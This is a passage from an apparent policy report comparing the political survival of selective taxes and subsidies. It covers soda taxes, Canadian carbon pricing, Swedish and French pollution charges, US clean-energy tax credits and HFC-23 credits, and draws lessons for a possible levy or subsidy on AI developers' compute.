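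Avoidance of cigarette taxes is sometimes far greater. Hoffer and colleagues cite an estimate that 60.9 per cent of the cigarettes sold in New York City had either no tax stamp or another state's stamp when state and city taxes came to $5.85 a pack. The tax stayed in force. Border shopping can turn shopkeepers into organised opponents, as in Chicago, but a government that wants to keep a tax can tolerate a great deal of avoidance.

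Campaign spending doesn't predict the result well either. In Berkeley, the industry spent $2.4 million against Bloomberg's $657,000 and lost, according to FoodPrint's *Soda Taxes Are Finally Succeeding*. It also lost in San Francisco, where it spent $19 million, about twice what supporters contributed in money and other help, according to *The Untapped Power of Soda Taxes*. In Cook County, the side that reportedly bought more advertising lost.

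### Revenue, payers and moral consensus

Supporters of Philadelphia's drink tax barely mentioned health. Powell and Leider (2020) report that supporters instead promoted the free pre-kindergarten classes the tax would fund. Repeal would therefore have taken a benefit from identifiable families. In Cook County, repeal threatened the general budget, which fewer people defend until job cuts begin. Supporters of refunded carbon charges hope the refunds will protect those charges from repeal in a similar way.

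Earmarking seems to help a tax that voters would otherwise reject, but some taxes last without it. The federal cigarette tax has had no popular programme attached to it for most of its history, and revenue from the British levy on sugary drinks goes into the national budget.

The effect of the share of voters who pay is harder to separate from the effect of moral judgment. In Allcott and colleagues' data, people in the poorest households get nearly twice as many calories from sugary drinks as those in the richest. Affluent cities such as Berkeley and Boulder therefore have fewer heavy soda drinkers and probably more people who look down on them. Waldman would attribute these cities' soda taxes to that disapproval, while Haavio and Kotakorpi's model would explain them by the small number of people who pay. The survival of the taxes doesn't show which explanation is right.

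Philadelphia's drinks tax is at least partial evidence that a selective tax can last without a moral consensus. Philadelphia is one of the poorest large American cities, its tax also covers diet drinks, and supporters did not ask voters to condemn anyone. The tax has still been in force for nearly ten years, although inflation has removed roughly a quarter of its real value. Denmark's old soft-drink tax and the American cigarette tax before 1964 also lasted without a moral consensus.

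A selective tax can therefore survive without moral consensus, at least at a modest rate. A very high rate may still need it, since none of these drinks taxes takes close to the 60 per cent of the price that European cigarette duties did. But smokers were a minority that was easy to outvote as well as condemned, and a few AI companies could also be easy to outvote without being condemned.

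## Canada's two carbon prices and Sweden's refunded charge

From 2019 to 2025, Canada priced greenhouse gas emissions in two ways under one law. Households paid a charge included in fuel prices and received a rebate, while large industrial plants paid only for emissions above a benchmark. The government abolished the household charge in April 2025 and kept the industrial one. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, so a difference in harm can't explain why the government kept only one. Sweden's charge on nitrogen oxides, which returns its revenue to the plants that pay it, has lasted since 1992 and helps narrow down the possible reasons.

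### The fuel charge and its rebate

The fuel charge began at $20 a tonne of carbon dioxide (all amounts for Canada are in Canadian dollars) and applied in provinces that had no comparable charge. Fuel producers and importers paid it, and according to Mondaq's *Canada’s Carbon Markets In Transition*, it reached consumers through pump prices and heating bills. The government planned to raise it from $65 in 2023–24 to $170 in 2030–31, according to the Parliamentary Budget Officer, who analyses public finances for Canada's parliament. In its last year the charge was $80, or about 18 cents on a litre of petrol.

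The government returned the revenue to the province it came from, mostly as payments to households. The amount depended on the province and household size, with a supplement for rural areas, but not on how much fuel the household bought. A family that drove less therefore paid less and received the same rebate. The last quarterly payment, in April 2025, was up to $456 for a family of four, according to Andersen's *Canada to Remove Consumer Carbon Price Effective April 1, 2025*.

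In 2019 the Parliamentary Budget Officer estimated that about 80 per cent of households would come out ahead. Poorer households gained most, because they spend less on fuel. The officer's *A Distributional Analysis of the Federal Fuel Charge* (2023) estimated that in Newfoundland and Labrador the poorest fifth of households would gain an average of $764 a year and the richest fifth $132.

These estimates compare only the charge a household pays with the rebate it receives. The budget officer also published a second set that added wider economic effects, such as lost jobs, and on that measure the average household in most income groups had a net loss. Global News reports that the office corrected this second set in 2024 because earlier versions had mistakenly included the effects of the industrial price. The correction changed the result little. Energy Connects' *Trudeau Carbon Tax in Crosshairs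 as Report Sparks Fresh Debate* notes that the officer did not consider alternative scenarios, so the estimates don't show whether another way of cutting emissions would have cost households less. The environment minister and the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, both claimed that the 2024 report proved them right, according to CTV News.

Poilievre made opposition to the consumer charge central to his election message. Mark Carney, running to lead the governing Liberals, also promised to end it, and ordered its end on his first day as prime minister in March 2025. MoneySense's *Why Canada is ending the consumer price on carbon* reports that the order took effect on 1 April, the day the rate was due to rise again. The Government of Canada's *Removing the consumer carbon price from Canadian law* (2025) then proposed permanently repealing the legal framework. The party that had introduced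 the charge abolished it after six years, although most voters who paid it were getting back more in cash than they paid.

### Did people notice the rebate?

A rebate can win support for a tax only if people know about it. The Smart Prosperity Institute (2022) describes a study by Erick Lachapelle, Matto Mildenberger and two colleagues, who surveyed the same Canadians five times between February 2019 and May 2020. In July 2019, soon after the first rebates, 55 per cent of respondents in Ontario and 75 per cent in Saskatchewan knew they had received one. In Alberta and British Columbia, where there was no federal rebate, more than a tenth of respondents thought they had received one. On average, people in Saskatchewan estimated their rebate at $268 when it was $444, and people in Ontario estimated theirs at $149 when it was $217.

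Support for carbon pricing barely changed. In Ontario it ended within two percentage points of where it started, and in Saskatchewan it rose by five points to 32 per cent. Party loyalty mattered far more, with 81 per cent of Liberal supporters in Saskatchewan favouring carbon pricing in the last round, compared with 13 per cent of Conservatives.

The researchers also tested whether better information would increase support by showing a random half of respondents in the two rebate provinces a copy of their own tax return with the true rebate amount highlighted. These people raised their estimates of the rebate but did not become more supportive. They also became less likely to believe that the rebate covered what they paid, even though most of them were gaining money. This effect was concentrated among Conservatives.

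Switzerland has returned part of its carbon tax to residents since 2008 through a discount on health insurance, but 85 per cent of respondents in a 2019 survey by the same team did not know about it. Showing people the amount slightly increased their support for the existing tax, but not for a higher one. In June 2021, Swiss voters narrowly rejected a climate law that would have raised both the tax and the rebate. By then the existing tax had lasted for more than a decade, even though most people did not know about the rebate.

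When the Canadian survey ended, the rate was still low and the rebate was a credit on the yearly tax return that was easy to miss. The government later paid the rebate directly every quarter, which should have made it harder to overlook. But the rate was also rising, and by the end it was four times its starting level.

The economist Scott Sumner argued on Econlib in 2021 that a large enough rebate could make a carbon tax as popular as a subsidy. He proposed raising $50 billion and paying out $100 billion, which would cost the budget as much as $50 billion of clean-energy subsidies. Repeal would then leave about nine voters in ten worse off. Canada never tried this, since it paid out only what it collected. But its politicians competed to promise repeal even though about four households in five already stood to lose money from it.

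The fuel charge is good evidence for Waldman's view that people respond to gross flows as well as net ones. It is weaker evidence about moral judgment, because the complaint that defeated the charge was about the cost of living, and voters can dislike higher fuel prices without feeling accused of wrongdoing.

### Charging plants above a benchmark

Canada's industrial system gives each plant a free allowance for every unit it produces. Suppose the benchmark for cement is 0.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of cement, and two plants each make 100,000 tonnes. Each can emit 80,000 tonnes for free. The first emits 90,000, so it owes $95 on each of the extra 10,000 tonnes, or $950,000. The second emits 70,000 and earns 10,000 credits, which it can sell to the first. Under an ordinary carbon tax of $95, the first plant would have owed $8.55 million.

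If the first plant cuts a tonne of emissions without producing less, it saves $95, just as it would under a tax. If it instead makes one tonne less cement, it avoids 0.9 tonnes of emissions, worth $85.50, but loses 0.8 tonnes of allowance, worth $76, so it saves only $9.50. The compute example did not have this effect because a developer's baseline stayed the same whatever it did. Canada's benchmark gives plants a larger allowance when they produce more, so it encourages cleaner production but does little to reduce output.

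The incentive also depends on the price of credits. If the first plant can buy them for $20, cutting a tonne saves it $20, even though the official price is $95.

This has happened in Alberta, the main oil-producing province, which runs its own version of the system. BOE Report's *Carney to visit Calgary on Friday to announce industrial carbon pricing deal* (2026) says that the province froze its official price at $95 in May 2025. In December it let companies invest in their own emission cuts instead of paying, and credits fell to as little as $17. The federal government can impose its own system on a province that falls below the national standard, but it chose not to. The environment minister, Julie Dabrusin, described this as a gesture of co-operation, according to Global News' *Feds didn’t push carbon price backstop in Alberta in show of co-operation* (2026). Saskatchewan went further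 and announced a pause in its industrial charge from April 2025, as KPMG's *Prepare for Carbon Price Changes on April 1, 2025* (2025) reports.

In May 2026, the federal government reached an agreement with Alberta and lowered the planned price for the whole country. Under the old plan, the price would have reached $170 by 2030. ICAP's *Canada publishes new carbon price trajectory* (2026) lists the new prices as $95 in 2026, $100 in 2027, $115 in 2030 and $130 in 2035. At 2 per cent inflation, $130 in 2035 would be worth about $109 in 2026 money, so the price would rise by only about 15 per cent in real terms over nine years.

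The agreement is also meant to raise the price that companies actually face. According to Mondaq's *Future Of Canada’s Carbon Markets Anchored By Canada-Alberta MOU Implementation Agreement*, from 2030 Alberta will set a minimum price for new credits, starting at $60 and reaching $110 in 2040. The two governments will also offer contracts that pay those who invest in cutting emissions if credits fall below a guaranteed price.

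Experts disagree about the deal. Michael Bernstein of Clean Prosperity, a group that promotes carbon pricing, called it modest progress because he doubted that the stricter plan would have worked. Dave Sawyer of the Canadian Climate Institute found that the deal also loosened the benchmarks, so companies could build up surplus credits and comply without cutting emissions. He called this "paper compliance", according to CityNews' *Alberta energy deal does little to reduce Canada’s emissions* (2026).

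The industrial price was still in force across most of Canada in late 2026, but pressure to weaken it continued. In October, federal, provincial and territorial officials met for the first time to discuss linking their carbon markets. In November, Ontario proposed cutting its industrial charges by $800 million between 2027 and 2031. Findlay (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that large electricity users wanted $2.8 billion in relief and that the premier was asking for more exemptions from the federal rules.

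The European Union gives Canada a reason to keep the price. It charges importers for the carbon emitted in making certain goods, minus any carbon price already paid in the country of origin. A Canadian exporter that avoided the carbon price at home could therefore face the EU charge at the border. But *Carbon Border Tax Tiff Could Undercut Canada-EU Alliance* (Beer, 2026) reports that Canada was seeking an exemption, which would remove much of this reason.

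### Sweden returns the money by output

Burning fuel at high temperatures produces nitrogen oxides, which harm people's lungs and acidify soil. Since January 1992, Sweden has charged large boilers and similar plants for each kilogram they emit, originally at a rate of 40 kronor. The regulator keeps less than 1 per cent of the revenue for administration and returns the rest to the same plants, in proportion to the heat and electricity they produce.

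*Innovation Effects of the Swedish NOx Charge* (Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner, 2009) reports that in 2007 the average plant emitted 205 kilograms of NOx per gigawatt hour of energy. The charge was 40 kronor a kilogram, so plants received a refund of about 8,200 kronor for each gigawatt hour they produced. Per gigawatt hour, a plant that emitted 150 kilograms paid 6,000 kronor and gained 2,200 after the refund, while one that emitted 300 paid 12,000 and lost 3,800. The average plant paid nothing on balance, but every plant could still gain by cutting its emissions.

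Emissions per unit of energy fell by 40 per cent in the first three years and by half between 1992 and 2007, from 407 to 205 kilograms per gigawatt hour. The charge probably doesn't account for the whole fall, since plants also had to meet legal emission limits. But most plants went well below those limits, which suggests that the charge had a substantial effect of its own. About a third of the early cuts cost little or nothing, because continuous monitoring, which was part of the policy, let operators see their emissions and adjust how they burned fuel.

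Total emissions, however, stayed at about 15,000 tonnes a year as Sweden extended the charge from about 200 plants to about 400 and the plants' energy output rose by 77 per cent. When a plant with average emissions per unit of energy produces more, its extra refund covers its extra charge, so the charge gives it no reason to produce less. Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner estimate that this distortion accounts for only about 3 per cent of the policy's total cost. If the plants had produced less, people would still have needed heat and electricity, and would have obtained much of the same energy elsewhere.

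Industry accepted the charge largely because of the refund. Only large plants could afford the monitoring equipment, and without a refund they would have been at a disadvantage against smaller competitors that paid nothing. In an article on refunded payments, Höglund Isaksson and Thomas Sterner argue that lower net payments reduce polluters' resistance, which lets a government set a rate high enough to have an effect. Sweden also exempted industries that faced unreasonably high costs, including cement, mining and oil refining, which removed some likely opponents.

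Inflation cut the rate's real value by 28 per cent between 1992 and 2007, but the charge remains in force. The Swedish EPA still requires plants that produce at least 25 gigawatt hours a year to report their emissions.

### France taxed less and paid for equipment

France also returned most of its air-pollution tax to the companies that paid it, but as subsidies for cleaner equipment. The tax began in 1985 with sulphur dioxide and covered nitrogen oxides from 1990, at a rate of about €23 a tonne. The government kept the rate low, at roughly 1 per cent of Sweden's, because it worried about competitiveness. About three-quarters of the revenue went on the subsidies, which usually covered 15 per cent of an investment's cost.

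Millock and Nauges, in *Ex Post Evaluation of an Earmarked Tax on Air Pollution*, studied 226 plants in the steel, coke and chemical industries between 1990 and 1998. They found that the tax reduced emissions but the subsidy increased them by more. In their model, a subsidy can raise emissions by making it cheaper for a plant to burn more fuel, much as the safety subsidy led the developer in the compute example to use 42 units instead of 40. They think the difference in rates, the type of subsidy and France's weaker monitoring all help explain why Sweden did better.

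In 2000, France replaced the tax with a general pollution tax and paid the subsidies from the government budget. Returning money to an industry may win its consent, but the French scheme did not last as long as the Swedish one and achieved much less.

### What protected the survivors

| Measure | Who pays | Who receives the money | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, fuel charge | Fuel buyers, through suppliers | Mostly households | Abolished after 6 years |
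| Canada, industrial price | Large plants above a benchmark | Cleaner plants and public funds | In force since 2019, but weaker |
| Switzerland, carbon tax | Fuel users | Residents and businesses | In force since 2008 |
| Sweden, nitrogen oxide charge | About 400 large plants | The same plants, by energy produced | In force since 1992 |
| France, air-pollution tax | About 1,450 sites | The same payers, for equipment | Replaced after 15 years |

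Having few payers seems to protect a charge from voters but not from lobbying. No Canadian election was decided by the price of cement emissions. But CityNews' *Feds, Alberta nearing deal on $130/tonne industrial carbon price by 2040* (2026) notes that oil sands companies have long wanted carbon pricing scrapped, and BOE Report describes Alberta and the oil industry lobbying for a later deadline. They got a slower increase rather than repeal, while the consumer charge kept rising on schedule until the government abolished it. Because this report's measure of political durability includes the real rate, the industrial price counts as having survived only in part.

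Canada also returned the money to households, so a refund clearly isn't enough by itself to keep a charge in place. A Swedish plant reports its emissions and energy output together, so its accountants can easily work out whether it gains. A Canadian driver saw the price of petrol every week but received the rebate at another time, calculated in another way. Sweden's refund also solved the paying plants' problem of competing with exempt ones. Canada's benchmarks do something similar for companies that compete with foreign producers.

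Low visibility also helped. Castanet's *Feds unveil new climate strategy with no details on Canada's emission commitments* reports that the Canadian government's 2025 budget described the effect of industrial pricing on household costs as negligible. Whether or not that is right, no household receives a bill for it. The Swiss tax suggests that even a charge on ordinary fuel users can last if few people think about it, although the 2021 vote shows that a campaign can quickly draw attention to the cost.

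Moral judgment could explain the Canadian outcome if voters think that a refinery deserves to pay for its emissions and a commuter doesn't, as Waldman's argument would predict. But the two prices also differed in how many payers they had, how visible they were and how the money was used, so the comparison can't isolate a moral cause. Sweden's charge is harder for Waldman to explain. The plants it covers heat homes and burn waste, and some are publicly owned. There is no obvious sign that Swedes considered running them shameful, yet this selective charge has lasted for more than three decades. Waldman could reply that the plants as a group pay almost nothing, but the dirtier ones still pay real money, though nobody seems to condemn what they do.

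### A refund among a few AI developers

A compute levy would resemble the Swedish charge in several ways. A few large companies with good accountants would pay the levy, and most of the public would never see a bill. If the government returned the revenue to developers, they would have less reason to fight it.

Sweden's refund works because no plant owner is very large. No owner has produced more than 12 per cent of the group's output in any one year, and an owner with that share would keep 88 per cent of the full incentive to cut emissions. In the earlier example of three equal developers, sharing out the levy's revenue removed any gain from adopting safety practices.

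A handful of developers could also agree not to adopt the practices. If the government returned all the revenue from the levy with safety rebate in proportion to compute used, each developer would then pay 30 a unit and get 30 back, so as a group they would lose nothing.

With a refunded levy, many small developers would all adopt the practices, but each would use 36 units instead of the best amount, 27. Each would cause harm of 648, compared with 486 under a levy whose revenue went elsewhere. Sweden could accept a refund that left total output unchanged because its main aim was to burn fuel more cleanly. The refund would be much less suitable for a government worried about the total amount of frontier training.

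The refund also penalises a company for sharing what it learns. Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner show that a plant that teaches others to emit less reduces the revenue available for its own refund. Suppose three developers each use 36 safe units, and one of them gives the other two a method that lowers their levy by 2 a unit. The other two would pay 144 less in total, and the developer that shared the method would lose a third of that, 48, from its refund. This is a serious fault in a policy meant to spread safety practices, particularly informal knowledge that a company can't patent and sell.

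The government would also need a fair measure of output. Heat and electricity are easy to count in gigawatt hours, but AI companies sell subscriptions, software and access to models, and some newer companies train models for years before selling much. A refund based on revenue would transfer money from these companies to established ones. The established companies might then defend the levy because of this transfer, which is also why critics would want to abolish it.

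## The clean-energy credits of the US Inflation Reduction Act

Unlike Canada and Sweden, which charged polluters, the United States put no price on carbon dioxide in the Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022 and instead offered tax credits to people and companies that produced or used cleaner technology. Congress cut most of these credits in July 2025, less than three years later. This counts against the idea that subsidies last because nobody is blamed and the recipients defend them.

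### Payments in place of a carbon tax

This approach is politically attractive. In a newspaper column, *Carbon tax medicine is a better Rx than green subsidy sugar*, the economist Timothy Taylor (2023) points out that a carbon tax raises everyone's fuel bills at once, while the changes it causes are scattered across the economy. Subsidies produce cheques and ribbon-cutting ceremonies, and their cost is mostly invisible because it consists of future taxes, borrowing and programmes that never get funded.

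Taylor thinks the subsidies are poor value. He cites a model by three economists in which cutting a tonne of carbon emissions costs $83 under the Act and $12 to $15 under a carbon tax. One reason is that the credits don't encourage anyone to use less energy, just as the safety subsidy in the compute example doesn't encourage anyone to use less compute.

The Act created or expanded 20 tax credits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *IRA Tax Credit Repeal in the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025). The two main ones for renewable electricity already existed. Someone building a wind or solar farm could choose the Investment Tax Credit, which refunds 30 per cent of the building cost when the project starts selling power, or the Production Tax Credit, which pays 2.75 cents per kilowatt-hour for the first ten years. Both rates are from Balkir's *Green Subsidies and Local Transitions*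 (2026). From 2025, two similar credits covered new plants using any zero-emission source, including nuclear power. Other credits went to existing nuclear plants, companies that captured carbon, manufacturers of solar, wind and battery parts, and buyers of electric cars.

The size of the credit depended partly on how a company carried out its project. A developer received the 30 per cent rate only if it paid its workers the prevailing wage. It could add 10 percentage points by using enough American-made content, and another 10 by building in certain areas that had relied on fossil fuels. A solar farm costing $100 million could earn a credit of $30 million, or $50 million with both bonuses. Using enough American-made content was worthwhile if it added less than $10 million to the cost.

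A safety subsidy could work the same way, paying AI developers the full rate if they accept outside evaluation and a bonus for stronger security, although officials would find the results harder to check than a payroll. Such conditions also raise costs, and Taylor notes that the wage and content rules make each tonne of avoided emissions more expensive.

### Why the cost estimates rose

Congress fixed the rate of most credits but set no limit on the total, so if twice as many people bought electric cars, the treasury would pay twice as much. The Society of Environmental Journalists, summarising a Washington Post analysis, gives an initial estimate of $369 billion for clean energy and says the total could reach $1 trillion. In January 2025, *Who will oppose a repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act’s clean energy* (Mihan and Fankhauser) cited a figure of up to $730 billion over ten years. Balkir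 reports a range from $391 billion to $1.2 trillion, which he attributes to uncertainty about how investors and producers would respond.

The credit for new electric cars shows how quickly the cost of a tax credit can grow. In 2023, about 488,000 people claimed an average of $6,709 each, or about $3.3 billion in total. The Joint Committee on Taxation, which estimates the cost of tax laws for Congress, later expected that ending the credit would save $77.8 billion over nine years, an average of $8.6 billion a year.

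Some of the spending rewarded projects that companies would have built anyway. Balkir compares counties that qualified for the fossil-fuel area bonus with similar counties that didn't. The qualifying counties gained 33 per cent more renewable capacity, but the difference shrank to 11 per cent once he allowed for projects that developers had already planned. A government paying for AI safety would have no comparable register of what AI developers had planned.

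### What the 2025 law cut and what it kept

On 4 July 2025, President Donald Trump signed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a budget law that cut taxes and spending. The table shows how it changed the main credits, with the Joint Committee's estimates of the savings up to 2033 or 2034. A minus sign means the change costs the treasury money.

| Credit | Terms under the 2025 law | Saving ($ billion) |
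|---|---|---|
| New, used and commercial electric vehicles | Ended for vehicles bought after 30 September 2025 | 189.7 |
| Home solar and geothermal systems | Ended after 31 December 2025 | 77.4 |
| Home efficiency improvements | Ended after 2025 | 21.2 |
| Vehicle chargers | Ended after June 2026 | 2.0 |
| New wind and solar farms | Must start construction by 4 July 2026 or produce power by the end of 2027 | 152.2, with the next row |
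| Other new zero-emission power, including nuclear | Full credit if construction starts before 2033 | See above |
| Clean-energy manufacturing | Earlier end for wind parts and critical minerals | 48.8 |
| Hydrogen | Must start construction before 2028, instead of 2033 | 5.9 |
| Existing nuclear plants | Kept | 0 |
| Carbon capture | Kept, with about 40 per cent more for reused carbon | −10.9 |
| Clean fuels | Extended from 2027 to 2029, with a lower maximum for aviation | −25.7 |

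Congress also opened the manufacturing credit to producers of metallurgical coal, which steelmakers use. These producers can claim it until the end of 2029, according to White & Case's *New law changes IRA Tax Credits*.

Wind and solar farms that had started construction before 2025 kept their old credits. The Joint Committee had estimated in 2023 that withdrawing the Act's additions to those credits would save $105.9 billion between 2026 and 2033, but Congress did not withdraw them. Investors who had already started building were therefore much safer than those who were still planning.

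The law also attached conditions to most of the surviving credits. Mondaq's *A Second Wind For Energy Tax Credits* explains that a project can lose its credit if it has prohibited ties to China, Iran, North Korea or Russia, or has received too much "material assistance" from companies that do. Almost a year after the law passed, developers were still waiting for the Treasury to explain which companies counted as having such ties. Conditions can make a subsidy serve a purpose such as safety, but they also let a later government narrow the subsidy without voting to end it.

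Officials can narrow the credits further through interpretation. Trump ordered the Treasury to enforce the wind and solar deadlines strictly, and the department issued a tighter definition of starting construction. A federal court threw out that definition shortly before the July 2026 deadline, but the ruling bound only the parties to the case.

### Defenders who voted for repeal

The Act's designers expected its beneficiaries to organise and protect it, according to the University of Pennsylvania's Kleinman Center. Much of the money went to places represented by Republicans, the party most likely to attempt repeal. Cleanview's *The Republicans Who Could Save The IRA* reports that 78 per cent of the solar, wind and battery projects built since the Act are in Republican districts. Their share of investment is smaller. Climate Power, which campaigned for the Act, cites a figure of $200 billion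 for 152 Republican districts, nearly half of clean-energy investment nationwide, in *Republicans Sell out Constituents, Vote to Cut Jobs and Raise Energy Costs*.

Mihan and Fankhauser identified 32 House Republicans who might oppose full repeal, based partly on the funds going to each district. In March 2025, 21 of them wrote to defend the credits, and 14 repeated their support in May. The House then passed its version of the bill by 215 votes to 214. Inside Climate News' *House Republicans Have Passed a Bill to Gut the IRA* reports that 13 of the 14 voted for it, and that the other missed the vote but had meant to support it. Buddy Carter of Georgia, whose district had seven projects and 4,462 jobs linked to the Act, voted for the bill.

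That vote is a harsh test of the defenders, because each member was voting on tax cuts, health care and most of Trump's programme as well as the credits. Some of them might have voted to keep the credits if the vote had been on the credits alone. They also had some influence on the bill, since House leaders kept the biofuel credits partly to meet their concerns. But a subsidy that can be repealed inside a larger bill needs defenders who care about it more than about everything else in the bill.

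Few voters were pressing them to do so. Gazmararian, Jensen and Tingley (2026), in *Why Biden-era clean energy investment policies had limited political returns*, linked survey answers to the locations of new projects. People who lived closer to the projects were more likely to have noticed them but no more likely to credit the Biden administration. They mostly credited their state's governor. The Center for Political Studies explains that the benefits reached people through private companies and after long delays, so voters couldn't easily tell who was responsible. Canadians also had trouble noticing their carbon rebate, although it was paid directly to them.

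When the House considered repealing the credits, many of the projects they were expected to support had not been built. Companies had announced $843 billion of investment but spent only $321 billion, according to Environmental Health News' *Republicans push to repeal clean energy tax breaks*. Someone who might have been hired at an unbuilt factory is unlikely to campaign for the tax credit that would help fund it.

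*Green Industrial Policy in the Voting Booth* (2026), a preprint, compares counties that received investment with similar ones that didn't and finds no consistent reward or punishment in the 2024 elections. A paper by Pike also finds no general effect, but it finds a shift of two to three percentage points towards the Democrats in communities exposed to both foreign competition and the decline of fossil fuels.

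Balkir has the best evidence that subsidies can win people over. In the counties that qualified for the area bonus, support for state renewable-energy requirements rose by 5 percentage points relative to the comparison counties. Among Republicans who did not identify strongly with the party, it rose by 10.5 points. Construction wages also rose by 7 per cent. These results are compatible with the election studies, because someone can come to like wind farms without knowing about a federal tax credit or changing their vote over it. They suggest that the expected support may have been growing too slowly to matter in 2025.

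### Party, recipients and approval

No Republican voted for the Act in 2022, according to Elliott in *House Republicans’ ‘Big Beautiful Bill’ Might Kill Jobs*. In April 2023, eight months after it became law, the House passed a bill to cut nearly all its clean-energy incentives by 217 votes to 215, according to Climate Power. Republicans in safe seats had more to fear from a challenger in their own party than from a Democrat. Of the 38 House Republicans who demanded full repeal in 2025, 28 represented districts that were at least 10 points more Republican than the country.

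But partisanship can't explain the whole pattern, because the credits for nuclear power and carbon capture survived, and Democrats had passed those too. The difference may depend partly on who received the money. Someone who has already bought an electric car and claimed the credit loses nothing when it ends, and next year's buyers don't yet know they will buy one. A company that owns a nuclear plant expects a payment every year and can hire a lobbyist to protect it. But wind and solar developers are organised companies too, and they lost most of their future credits, so having concentrated recipients was not enough to protect a credit.

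Approval of the technology fits the outcome better. pv magazine USA's *Republicans pushing for clean energy tax credit* (2026) reports that Republicans who wanted full repeal called the Act the "Green New Scam", and Trump's dislike of wind power is well known. The credits for nuclear plants, biofuels and carbon capture went to industries that Republicans viewed more favourably. Public opinion can't have driven the cuts to solar, which polls regularly find to be the country's most popular energy source, according to the same article.

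This complicates Waldman's contrast between taxes and subsidies. He did not feel judged for not buying a Tesla, and the credits may well have offended very few people who declined them. Opponents objected to using public money to support other people's choices. Ralph Norman, a Republican whose district had six projects linked to the Act, said that taxpayers should not have to "prop up any one industry". A selective tax may require influential people to disapprove of those who pay it, while a subsidy requires them at least to tolerate those who receive it. Toleration is easier to win than disapproval, but a new majority can withdraw it just as quickly.

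### Attempts to restore the credits

In April 2026, four House Republicans introduced a bill, developed with building-trade unions, to restore several of the credits. pv magazine USA's *Republican legislators seek to restore clean energy tax credits* (2026) cites an industry report attributing a 14 per cent fall in solar installations in 2025 to that year's law. The solar credits were still available throughout 2025, so any effect must have come from uncertainty about the future.

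Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November 2026. Canary Media's *Solar PAC got revenge on clean energy’s enemies in Congress* reports that most of the Republicans targeted by a solar industry campaign group lost their seats. Their defeats may have had little to do with the credits, since McDermott (2026), in *Democrats plan to push clean energy to lower bills*, reports that climate was not a central issue in the election. Democrats lack the votes to override a presidential veto. The political scientist Leah Stokes told McDermott she was optimistic about extending the tax credits because some Republicans support them, but Abrahams (2026), in *What Do the Results of the Midterm Elections Mean for Clean Energy*, thinks the federal climate cuts are unlikely to be reversed.

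A bill from Senator Ron Wyden would protect certain credits by keeping them until 2032 or until six years after a year in which electricity prices or demand rose by a set amount, whichever came later. The credits would last longer when people were most worried about their bills, but a later Congress could still repeal the rule.

### Repeal as a source of money

Republicans also wanted the money that repealing the credits would save. In March 2025, they were considering repeal to help offset up to $4.5 trillion of tax cuts, according to S&P Global (2025). The savings in the table add up to about $500 billion, roughly a ninth of that. Budget pressure explains why Republicans considered cutting the credits, but not which ones they chose to cut, since the same law increased spending on carbon capture and clean fuels.

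A legislature that repeals a tax loses revenue and has to cover the gap, as Cook County did when it gave up its drinks tax, whereas one that repeals a subsidy can keep the general taxes that paid for it and spend the money on something else. Waldman's fiscal equivalence therefore holds only while both the subsidy and the taxes that fund it are in force, and following his advice not to match each subsidy with its own tax makes it easier to cancel the subsidy alone. In his Interfluidity post, he expects well-run governments to face hard spending limits only rarely, but the 2025 law suggests that even without such limits, a subsidy is at risk when a majority wants something else more.

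An open-ended subsidy is especially vulnerable to cuts, because the more people use it, the more the government would save by repealing it. In 2023, the Joint Committee on Taxation estimated that repealing the new investment credit for clean electricity would save $90.5 billion between 2026 and 2033. In 2025, it estimated that only restricting the credit would save $136.7 billion over the same period. The Congressional Research Service warns that changes in data and methods make the two figures hard to compare, but legislators rely on the latest estimate when they look for savings.

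A smaller manufacturing credit had a fixed budget of $10 billion, and officials had awarded all of it by January 2025. The 2025 law is expected to save nothing from this credit because no future spending was left to cancel. The cap and quick payment protected the money but also limited what it could achieve.

The older credits may have lasted so long partly because they were smaller. The Investment Tax Credit dates from 1978 and the Production Tax Credit from 1992, and Trump himself signed an extension of the former in 2020. Congress repeatedly moved their expiry dates, and neither credit was yet part of a programme that might cost a trillion dollars. Being subsidies helped the credits survive for decades, and in 2025 it still protected companies that had started building. It gave little protection to future recipients once the cost had grown and the party in power disliked where the money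 was going.

A safety subsidy paid per unit of compute could reach that point much faster. In the running example, it costs 504 for one developer using 42 units. If the developer's compute grew fivefold in a year and the subsidy rate stayed the same, the cost would rise to 2,520. A fixed grant for adopting the practices would stay at about 304, so a government looking for savings would have much less reason to cancel it.

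## Payments to those who do harm: HFC-23 credits and compensated abolition

The companies that claimed the Inflation Reduction Act's credits were building things that most Americans like or tolerate. Paying people to stop doing harm is harder to defend. On Waldman's account, wide condemnation of an activity makes a tax on it easier to keep. The same condemnation could turn people against a subsidy, because the money goes to those who did the harm. In his Interfluidity post, Waldman describes a subsidy offer as "a market bid" that injures nobody who declines it, but he doesn't discuss how other people see those who accept.

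Chemical factories in developing countries once earned carbon credits for destroying HFC-23, a waste gas, and British slave owners received £20 million when Parliament abolished slavery. Abolition is relevant here only for the politics of the payment, and the comparison does not imply that AI development is morally similar to slavery.

### A waste gas worth more than the product

HCFC-22 is a refrigerant that manufacturers also use to make certain plastics. Producing it creates a small amount of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas. The United Nations credited each tonne of HFC-23 as equal to 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016) cites a later estimate of 14,800.

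Under the UN's Clean Development Mechanism, a project in a developing country earned one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in other gases, that it kept out of the atmosphere. Companies in richer countries could buy these credits instead of cutting their own emissions. The money came mostly from European companies and their customers, not from general taxes.

According to *QA Industrial Gases* (2010) by Carbon Market Watch, which campaigned against the credits, destroying HFC-23 cost about €0.17 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, while a credit could sell for as much as €12. Suppose a factory makes 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year and produces 3 tonnes of HFC-23 as waste for every 100 tonnes of HCFC-22. Destroying the 300 tonnes of HFC-23 would cost about €0.6 million and earn 3.51 million credits, worth about €42 million at €12 each.

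The gap arose because buyers paid for the harm avoided rather than the cost of avoiding it. The safety subsidy in the compute example works the same way, paying 12 for practices that cost 8, but the price of HFC-23 credits was 70 times the cost.

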